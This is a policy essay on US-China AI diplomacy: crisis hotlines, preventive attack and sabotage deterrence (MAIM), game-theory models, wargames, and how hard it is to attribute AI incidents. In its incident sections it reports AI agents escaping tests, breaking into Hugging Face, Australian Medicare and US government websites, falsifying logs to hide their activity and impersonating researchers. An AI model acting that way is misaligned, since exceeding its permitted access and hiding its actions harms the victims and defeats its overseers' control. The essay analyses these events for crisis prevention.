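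The Tsinghua collection contains a milder form of the Chinese doctrine. Sun Chenghao of CISS says a lack of strategic trust and the difficulty of verification limit what the two countries can do about nuclear weapons and AI. He advises them to build on principles they already share instead of rushing into substantive military talks, and he sees much more room for cooperation on civilian risks. Xiao also thinks official talks need "a minimum level of mutual confidence" to make meaningful progress.

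Two other contributors come close to the American position. Dong observes that the Moscow-Washington hotline settled no fundamental dispute but several times gave leaders a few hours to think. She wants the two governments to add an arrangement for fast-moving information crises to their existing channels, so they can consult before responding to a suspicious video. They would not have to set aside their disagreements to do this.

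Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a line with a deliberately narrow job. Officials would use it to establish whether a reported AI anomaly was real or faked, and whether it was spreading, without trying to settle who was to blame. They would exchange a short set of facts:

- when the incident happened and which sector it affected
- how confident they were about its source
- any signs of deception
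- what they had done to contain it

Such a hotline needs less trust than a general crisis channel because technicians can check the caller's claims. It still needs some trust, since a government may not want to admit which of its networks an incident has damaged.

The Chinese concern that procedures encourage risky behaviour also applies less to AI accidents than to military encounters. A navy might sail near a rival's coast more often if it felt safer, but an AI company does not choose to let its agents escape, and it would face lawsuits and public anger at home whether or not Washington could call Beijing. The concern applies more when a military deploys AI on purpose, for example in drones that patrol near China. Sun therefore has good reason to treat civilian and military talks separately.

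Chinese leaders do not apply the doctrine rigidly either. At the White House in September, Xi called for regular communication between the two militaries to help prevent crises, even as he pressed Trump to oppose Taiwan's independence. His officers may still not answer in an emergency, and Americans remember calls that went unanswered in earlier crises.

Xiao's plan draws on both views. She would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, then let these develop into a fuller crisis mechanism as the dialogue matures. The first step requires little trust and may help build it if the contacts work.

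### What China wants, and what it has avoided

Prominent Chinese figures called for talks well before Trump's visit. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

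Chinese scholars want equal status in return. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two sides to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models, but says China would not accept assessment or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai also says AI security should not become a pretext for restricting open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. Similarly, in March the chair of a Chinese standards group, Zhou Bowen, who also directs Shanghai AI Lab, suggested looking for ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

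Xiao recommends starting the talks with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where she sees the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Bessent likewise said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from such groups. Xiao thinks child protection and the effects of AI on jobs might be the easiest subjects politically, though progress on them would not help a government trying to understand an attack on its power grid.

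China also wants to avoid appearing to set the world's AI rules with the United States alone. In June foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In July representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, the broadcaster DW reported. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. These countries are potential customers and supporters, which gives China a reason to keep any bargain with Washington modest. This need not prevent an incident channel, because the two governments can run one without writing rules for anyone else.

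The first round gave China an opening to talk about chips because the two sides held it under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. China's commerce ministry announced this on 24 September, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Thorbecke had urged the governments to keep AI safety separate from their economic contest, so that neither could use it as leverage. The US had also put its treasury secretary in charge, so the arrangement was probably not China's choice alone.

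Chinese officials have openly refused to discuss very few subjects in 2026. More often, they have avoided specifics. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that when a reporter asked on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side, the foreign ministry had "no information available at this time". Guo did not directly answer a question about slowing down. American participants say the Chinese delegates dismissed loss of control in Geneva, but Xi now raises the subject himself.

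Military AI is a more delicate subject. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement with Xinhua's. In Xinhua's version, Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of military action. Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing wished to publish, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a specific promise. A Chinese officer who had seen only Xinhua's version would not know of any promise about military operations.

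## Would fear of the other side's AGI lead to an attack?

The agreement Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would keep people involved in any major military operation, but it would not stop a leader from ordering one. An American or Chinese leader who believed the other side was months away from an AI system powerful enough to dominate their country might consider destroying that system first.

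An attack driven by this fear would be preventive, meaning that a state uses force or sabotage now because it expects to be in a worse position later. This differs from a pre-emptive attack, in which the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon and the reactor was not yet running. Other governments have had similar fears and held back. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme while only America had the bomb, and American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but never did.

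### How well-informed governments can still end up fighting

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to find one. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to each state, which is half of 100 minus the 10 lost by fighting. Any division that gives each state more than 40 is better for both than war.

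One reason states might fail to reach a deal that avoids war is private information. A state may be stronger than it looks but unable to prove it, because weak states also claim to be strong. Another reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Both know that one state's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 per cent next year. War will then be worth 80 to that state, so it will accept nothing less, leaving its rival with 20 at most. The rival can get 40 by fighting this year. The rising state would gladly promise its rival 45 for good, since the remaining 55 is more than the 40 it would get from a war now, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is strong.

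Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced the danger of attack to shifts in power that are both large and fast. A rising state can use concessions now to make up for what its rival will lose later, but if power shifts quickly, it may not have enough to offer in time. Strategists worry about AGI because a lead of a few months might cause such a shift.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the choice facing a government that fears falling behind in AI. Let 1 stand for the best outcome it can imagine and 0 for ruin. Attacking the rival's AI programme now is worth 0.30, a low figure because the attack might start a war. Waiting is worth 0.50 if the rival gains no decisive advantage and 0.05 if it does. If the government puts the chance of such an advantage at q, waiting is worth

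0.50 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q = 0.50 − 0.45q.

Attacking looks better once this falls below 0.30, which happens when q is above about 0.44.

Suppose the government starts with q at 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.23, so it has a motive to attack. Talks could remove that motive without any promise or concession from the rival. If they persuade the government that the rival is further from a breakthrough than it thought, and q falls to 0.3, waiting is worth 0.365 and the government no longer has a motive to attack.

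Truthful talks could also raise q. A government that weighs evidence consistently can't expect new evidence to reassure it, because if it did, it should already be less worried. For example, a calm government with q at 0.3 might receive an honest technical briefing that has a one-in-three chance of raising q to 0.6 and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 0.15. The average is still 0.3, but if q rises, the government gains a motive to attack that it did not have before, while if q falls, it stays peaceful as it already was.

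Honest information about who is ahead can remove a motive to attack only from a government that is already frightened enough to have one. It can only give a calm government a motive or make no difference. Mazarr thinks both governments are fairly calm. He writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual contest with no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If he is right, there is little fear for detailed talks about capabilities to remove for now. This does not weaken the case for agreeing on incident procedures, which need not reveal who is ahead.

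Talks alone also do not change the 0.05, the value to the government of the outcome if it loses, but better defences might raise it. If the government could count on 0.20 instead, waiting would be worth 0.50 − 0.30q, and attacking would look better only when q was above 0.67. A government with q at 0.6 would then wait, even if it had learned nothing new about its rival.

One RAND paper, which compares the AI contest to a pentathlon, gives a reason to think the 0.05 may be too low. The first country to develop advanced AI might suffer serious harm from the disruption it caused, and a country that lost this first event but managed the risks better could then pull ahead. This would reassure a government only if it expected to survive until then.

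### When each fears that the other will strike first

In the worked example, only one government is afraid. In an essay that became part of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling considered what happens when both sides fear a surprise attack. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

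The same numbers can describe this situation if q now means the chance that the other side will attack first, but here each government's q depends on the other's. Suppose both start at 0.20, and each raises its estimate by 0.8 of any rise in the other's. A scare adds 0.10 to Washington's estimate. Beijing notices that Washington is more nervous and adds 0.08 to its own, which leads Washington to add another 0.064, and so on. The additions shrink each time, but Washington's q still ends at about 0.48, above the 0.44 at which it has a motive to attack, and Beijing's ends at about 0.42. Without these reactions, the scare would have raised Washington's q only to 0.30.

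An AI rivalry could start such a cycle before either country had made a breakthrough. If American officials thought Beijing feared an American breakthrough, they might expect Chinese sabotage and prepare to disable the Chinese units that would carry it out. Chinese officials who detected those preparations would have a new reason to move first.

When two governments each fear a surprise attack by the other, both want to be believed when they say they don't plan one. Their word may not be enough, since a government planning a surprise attack would deny it too. A government facing a commitment problem can't reassure its rival as easily, because the rival fears what that government will be able to do next year, whatever it intends now.

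The Cold War superpowers reduced their fear of a first strike mostly by building forces that could survive one. Frelinger and Mueller base their Rideout strategy on this precedent. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that fear of surprise attack was widespread in the 1950s, but that crises had become less intense by the late 1960s. This history supports protecting data centres and military networks at least as much as it supports talks, although the hotline and the first arms control agreements date from the same period.

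### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

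Their argument starts with a state that tries to be the only one with superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate everyone else, an advantage they compare with that of the Spanish conquistadors over the Aztecs. If it loses control, the system may endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival will sabotage the project rather than wait. Its methods could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on the data centres. Once every state understands this, none will dare to seek sole control.

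MAIM is partly a prediction about how governments will behave and partly advice on how to use that behaviour. Mazarr notes that the three also want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and to stop rivals reaching superintelligence first, but he regards deterrence by sabotage as the core of their strategy. In the worked example's terms, they think a determined bid for superintelligence pushes q close to 1 and that losing would be worth almost nothing. On those assumptions, attacking is the obvious choice, even at considerable risk.

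Within days, three RAND researchers responded in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that the threat was credible. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also race ahead, hoping to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it and then be able to block the attack. Mazarr repeated the main points in a later essay.

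A defender of MAIM could reply that a saboteur does not need to hit hundreds of sites. Corrupting one crucial training run might delay the leader by months, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put that kind of covert operation at the bottom of their range of possible attacks. Such sabotage would work better for delaying a rival once than for stopping it permanently. A laboratory that discovered the damage could restore an earlier copy of the model and improve its security, so the saboteur would have to find another way in or use more force.

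Rehman and colleagues were even more worried about what would happen if governments took the doctrine seriously. Each would watch the other's AI work with near paranoia, because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," a phrase Mazarr quotes from the reply. This objection and the claim that the threat is not credible can both be right. A government has little reason to fear an attack that it knows cannot succeed, but a leader might order an attack that was bound to fail, or fear one that nobody was planning.

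MAIM also resembles the Cold War less than its name suggests. As Mazarr points out, peace between the nuclear powers depended on neither being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. MAIM depends on both sides being able and ready to attack first, so it would recreate some of the conditions that made the 1950s frightening.

If governments are likely to behave as MAIM predicts, they have more reason to talk. Each would want the other to know which AI projects it would treat as a bid for dominance, and neither would want to cross the other's line by accident. But the line would be hard to define. A rule based on computing power would go out of date, and a rule based on capabilities would depend on tests that each country runs on its own models. A government might also stay just below the stated line and use the time to protect its data centres.

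Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI and make society more resilient. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A state that is falling behind can break a promise not to attack as easily as a rising state can break a promise not to exploit its strength, so his plan relies mainly on resilience.

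He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others. Scientists would have to check its discoveries, and factories would need time to make new products. By Powell's reasoning, such slow change would leave room for bargaining. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, there may be less room, though faster research would not necessarily speed up factories and armies as much.

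### Would losing the race mean defeat?

In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence only if it let one state either destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they could be used or build a nearly perfect defence against them. He considers both unlikely.

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could move its launchers at random, which no intelligence could predict without more information. If AI made submarines visible in the oceans, the United States could put some in Lake Superior and China some in Qinghai Lake.

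A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would not be much safer for the attacker. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also isolate those systems more thoroughly from outside networks. A perfect missile defence would be harder still, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a state could deliver nuclear bombs in other ways, even by smuggling them into the rival's country in advance.

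His example of what this means for a weaker state is North Korea, which has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy by comparison, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. A country that fell far behind in AI but kept its nuclear forces would likewise have a good chance of surviving. If that outcome were worth 0.30 or more in the worked example instead of 0.05, no value of q would make attacking better than waiting.

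Nuclear weapons also make attacking less attractive. Fearon says they turned war between major powers from a wrestling match into an auction, won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear escalation. A strike on data centres that China regarded as vital would start such an auction. If this risk cut the value of attacking from 0.30 to 0.10, q would have to exceed 0.89 for attacking to look better. The risk would be much lower for a covert cyberattack. Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that threats of retaliation work poorly against such attacks because the victim may not know whom to blame.

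Fearon argues most convincingly against the idea that the first country to reach AGI could conquer the other. He accepts that AGI might help a country take less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also expects AGI to help people undermine trust in governments through propaganda. Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion much better than they protect its rulers from losing public support, so the Chinese Communist Party might think it had a lot to lose even if no foreign army could invade. Fearon takes no considered view on AI systems that act on their own against everyone's interests, so the chapter does not address the fear that a rival might lose control of its AI.

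Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. Mueller argues that whether states attack depends on what their leaders believe about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about reciprocal fears in an intense crisis. Those fears could grow if AI even slightly improved a country's chances of disarming its rival. The rival would probably respond with new weapons or alert procedures, which might create other dangers.

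### What mathematical models add

Researchers have also used game theory to work out when two countries in an AI race would attack, cheat or hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with the simplest case, in which the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but Root models the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. The predicted outcome is therefore mutual sabotage.

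Talking would not help in this game. Even if the American government were certain that China would cooperate, it would still gain by sabotaging China. In the situation Schelling described, by contrast, a government that is sure the other will hold back prefers to hold back too. The value of talks therefore depends heavily on which game is closer to the real rivalry. If most of the danger comes from mutual fear, reassurance can be enough. If each side would gain from sabotage even when it felt safe, the two governments need penalties or a change in what they stand to gain.

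Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough. Each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by punishing betrayal. Finally, Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or a loss of control, which could create conditions for them to cooperate on stopping the spread of dangerous systems.

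In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model two countries that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each country can keep to an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. As AGI seems to get nearer, there is less time left to punish a cheater, so the threat of punishment deters less.

The threat of sanctions may deter cheating less as AGI gets closer. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given month, the average wait is 20 months, so a country caught cheating now would face a long period of sanctions before AGI arrived. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the average wait is only two months, and a cheater might decide to put up with the sanctions. Sytsma and Moon conclude that only measures affecting what happens after AGI may then be enough to deter cheating. They want governments to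 develop these measures early, while ordinary punishments can still support them.

This is a better argument for early talks than the claim that information always calms people down. It also suggests that talks alone have limits, because a deal about life after AGI faces the commitment problem again. In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but not cheating simply to reach AGI first, unless others are likely to detect it.

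Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reach a more hopeful conclusion than Root does in the simplest game, arguing that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Game theory can show what follows if losing the race is ruinous or if the race endangers both countries, but someone has to estimate how likely and how bad those outcomes are before a president can decide which conclusion to accept. Another RAND model treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of arriving first and the perceived risks, including loss of control and war between great powers. Talks might change those perceptions.

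### What simulations have found

RAND built a game called Breakwater to study when countries in an AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, either to secure a lead or to stop a rival from reaching AGI first. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) says that RAND also uses the game to study how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect players' willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

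The case for early talks depends on very similar questions. RAND describes what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. They can guide later research, but they don't establish how often real governments would attack.

In an earlier series of RAND exercises, participants had to recommend how the US government should respond to the arrival of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

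This is some evidence that definitions matter in a crisis. If two American officials can disagree about how urgent a situation is because they define AGI differently, an American and a Chinese official may disagree even more. The result also suggests a problem for any channel that relies on established procedures, because the officials most afraid of losing the race may be the most willing to ignore those procedures. But the exercise does not show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. Participants who were already more hawkish may have been more inclined to believe in one.

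Some games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, have ended in military action. Typically, four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies developing AI. In a paper, the game's developers found that governments which thought they were falling behind sometimes used force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI", as Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported. The developers said this concern had grown over time.

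The finding makes preventive attack more than a theoretical possibility, since players chose it without relying on a formal model. But the people who design and run a game partly shape its result. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team chose to block all chip exports to China. The moderator then supplied the consequence, telling the players that the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

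Players also know that nobody will die if they choose badly, so they may take risks that a president would refuse, or attack just to see what happens. A game about AGI usually assumes that AGI will arrive soon enough to matter, which many real officials doubt. But real leaders also face domestic pressures and exhaustion that a one-day game can't easily reproduce, so the real risk of an attack could be higher or lower than games suggest.

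Such games can still show organisers how an attack might come about and which decisions players find hard. To measure whether earlier talks prevent attacks, researchers would have to run the same scenario many times and randomly choose which teams had met beforehand. Even if meeting beforehand halved the share of games with an attack, from 30 to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 120 games with earlier meetings and 120 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Researchers do not appear to have made this comparison in any published game on the AGI race.

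In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a War on the Rocks article, League and Dawson (2026) call for wargames designed more like scientific experiments and repeated often enough to test specific hypotheses, in contrast to games for teaching or exploring ideas. They have also tried AI systems as players in a game about two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. AI players would make hundreds of repetitions practical, but League and Dawson accept that researchers must first calibrate them. Otherwise, a study might measure how a language model portrays a crisis instead of how a president would handle one.

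The problem extends beyond games about AGI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticized researchers for doing too little to test claims that AI makes conflict more likely. The historical evidence on preventive attacks in general is firmer, but no state has attacked another to stop it from reaching AGI.

### Which fears information could remove

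Information helps most when a government overestimates its rival. If American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese laboratory was about to build a decisive system, credible evidence that it was not would remove their reason to attack it. But they would be hard to persuade, because a laboratory that was close to such a system would also have reason to say it was far away, especially if Beijing feared American sabotage. Beijing itself may not know how close the laboratory is. Sytsma and Moon point out that a state whose AI industry is not transparent even to its own officials can't prove to others what that industry is doing.

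Mutual fear of a surprise attack is easier to reduce, at least when neither side wants to strike. For example, Washington could tell Beijing in advance about an exercise that might look like preparations for a cyberattack, and Beijing could ask about unusual activity before responding. Each has reason to correct the other's mistake quickly, because fear on either side endangers both. The information would still have to match what each side's intelligence agencies could observe.

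Talks might also address the fear that the other country will lose control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat this as a reason for sabotage, but the country developing the system does not want to lose control either. It could show its rival how its safeguards work if they are good. Admitting that they are poor might alarm the rival, but it would also give both governments a chance to fix the problem before either considered force. The rival could offer technical help, for example, which would usually be safer than bombing a data centre.

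The commitment problem is much harder to solve by talking. Suppose China were about to gain a decisive lead and American officials knew it. Better information would only confirm their fear, and they would have little reason to trust Chinese promises about the future. China could slow down in a way that the Americans could check, or the United States could become able to withstand falling behind. Without one of these changes, better information about Chinese progress might mainly help American officials decide when to attack.

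## Could an AI accident be mistaken for an attack?

The United States and China could end up fighting even if neither plans a preventive attack. An AI system in one country might accidentally damage something in the other, and the victims might mistake the accident for an attack by the first country's government. Xiao and Dong at Tsinghua have both warned of such mistakes. The AI incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to find out whose AI system was responsible for a break-in, though none of them was a crisis between the two countries.

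### Why the source is hard to identify

Attribution means working out which system carried out an intrusion, who was running it, and whether anyone intended the result. Ordinary software usually fails by crashing or giving wrong answers. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task through many steps it chooses itself, can fail by pursuing the task in ways its makers never authorised, leaving the kind of traces that investigators associate with a human attacker. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July divided up work among themselves and, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Investigators therefore have less reason than they once did to treat concealment as a sign of a guilty person.

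The same records can therefore fit very different explanations. A company's agent may have escaped from a test, or a customer's agent may have gone wrong during routine work. A criminal may have sent an agent to steal something, or an intelligence service may have ordered the break-in using a model that anyone can rent. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, distinguished between accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The difference matters a great deal to a government deciding how to respond, but officials may be unable to determine it from the records alone.

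Identifying the model behind a break-in would not necessarily show who was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities OpenAI's agents showed in July. Anyone can download an open-source model, so a break-in by a Chinese one might be the work of a Chinese agency or of a criminal in Europe. An agent's name for itself is even weaker evidence, because anyone could have typed it. Agents that took over a German programmers' wiki in May and June used names such as "OpenAI researcher", according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) still described the agents only as "believed to be OpenAI's".

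Company tests can be especially misleading because developers sometimes run them with weaker safeguards than their public products have, as OpenAI did in July. If a Chinese investigator gave the public version of a model the same task and it refused, the investigator might correctly conclude that someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. The investigator might then suspect sabotage, even if the developer had removed them for a safety test.

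### How long it took to trace the 2026 incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. When the company announced it on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. The company had plenty of evidence, and eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July. No one established whose agents were responsible until nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

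Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". The victim had treated an accident as a possible crime, and OpenAI's voluntary admission settled the question of intent. Beijing would have less reason to accept such an admission from Washington.

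One of OpenAI's teams saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realize how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's own technical report that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An official in Washington who asked the wrong team at OpenAI in June might have received an honest but false assurance that nothing was wrong.

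The delay was much longer in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public.

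Nobody at Services Australia, the agency responsible, saw the email for almost 36 hours. On 15 September its staff confirmed the weakness, rated the impact as low, told the national signals intelligence agency and took the website offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

Of the 92 days between the intrusion and that last step, about 54 passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened, another 29 before it told the government, and the final nine inside the government. OpenAI said it spent the time after its discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a hasty warning that named the wrong system could itself cause alarm. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and called the way OpenAI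 had notified his government unacceptable.

A hotline between governments could not have shortened the first 54 days, because nobody yet knew there was anything to report. It might have eliminated most of the last nine days, but it could have shortened the middle 29 only if OpenAI had told the US government promptly. Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would both first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Medicare delays may be longer than those in a real emergency, since the website held no patient records and the intrusion did not shut it down. If a hospital closed, people would notice immediately, but investigators would still have to trace the cause.

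OpenAI's agents also caused trouble on US government websites in the summer of 2026. The security firm Transluce said that one of them tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Another used login credentials it had found online to reach public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI confirmed the Census case but was still investigating the Education Department one, and the department found no sign that its website was affected. OpenAI said it had told the agencies "in recent weeks" and that none of the incidents was a breach. Former officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions like these (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). The agents came from an American company, so these cases do not show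 how Washington would react to agents from a Chinese company.

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, responded to the German wiki episode on 17 September. Global Times reported its warning that agents that gather on open websites are harder to detect and trace, and that slow disclosure by companies makes the risk worse. The ministry treated the episode as a safety failure during a company's tests. This suggests that Chinese security officials can accept such an explanation, at least when the website is German, the damage is small and journalists have already reported what happened.

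### A hypothetical case: a hospital network goes down

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic damage. He gave the example of a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system had launched by accident. In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an agent that gets onto the internet and disables the computer network of several hospitals in a large Chinese city. Doctors cannot open patient records or see test results. The company discovers its agent's role after ten hours and tells the US government an hour later, much faster than OpenAI did in 2026. The table shows what each government would know if neither contacted the other.

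| Time since the failure | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The hospitals' computers are down. Nobody knows why, and the news may not have left the city. | Nothing. |
| 12 hours | An AI agent did the damage, working through servers in several countries. Nobody knows who was running it. | An American company's agent was probably responsible. The company has stopped it but does not yet know what else it did. |
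| 48 hours | The agent probably used an American model. Investigators cannot tell who gave it the task, or why. | The company's records show what task the agent had and most of what it did. |

After two hours, nobody in Washington knows enough to send a warning. A warning would make little difference to the hospitals' first decisions, because managers would disconnect the network and send ambulances elsewhere whatever the cause.

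A warning would be most valuable at around 12 hours. Without one, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the hospitals were only the first target. They might disconnect hospitals in other cities, put military cyber units on alert and prepare to retaliate. American intelligence might detect the alert, and the United States might respond with its own, starting the kind of fear cycle that Schelling described.

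Washington could instead tell Beijing when the agent started, which internet addresses it used and when the company stopped it. Chinese engineers could compare these details with their own logs. If the details matched, officials would have good reason to bring the hospitals back online and to delay retaliating or making a public accusation. They might still keep some units on alert until they were sure no other agents were loose.

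Beijing might also call before the company had told Washington anything. An American official could deny that the government had ordered an attack, if the right agencies had confirmed this, but could not rule out that an American company was responsible. A firmer answer might take a long time. In September OpenAI expected its review of past agent activity to take months more, although it had already notified dozens of organisations, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *OpenAI智能体或曾四处“越界” 侵入政府机构大学等网站*. American officials might honestly have to say "we don't know yet" for weeks, which would sound evasive in a crisis.

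By 48 hours, patients might have died and the public would be demanding to know who was responsible. Australian officials worried about publicity even in the much less serious Medicare case. On 18 September, one of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would report the breach publicly. The chief information security officer at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, according to Information Age. If Beijing had already accused Washington in public, Chinese leaders who accepted a warning at this stage would have to take back what they had told their own people. The warning could still persuade them not to retaliate, or not to retaliate again.

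Even if Beijing fully believed a warning, it could still demand compensation, open a criminal investigation or ban American models from Chinese hospitals. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether a crime had been committed, even though OpenAI itself had reported the intrusion. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that developers who give agents their instructions may be liable for what the agents do, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Beijing could also accept that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack and still blame the US government for failing to control its companies.

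### Reasons to doubt or withhold a warning

Chinese officials might not believe the warning, particularly during a wider crisis. Suppose they think an innocent government is five times as likely as a guilty one to provide such a convincing account. In a quiet month, they might at first think an accident four times as likely as an attack. After the warning they should think it 20 times as likely, which puts the chance of an attack at just under 5 per cent. During a confrontation over Taiwan, they might at first think an attack four times as likely as an accident. The same warning would leave the chance of an attack at 44 per cent.

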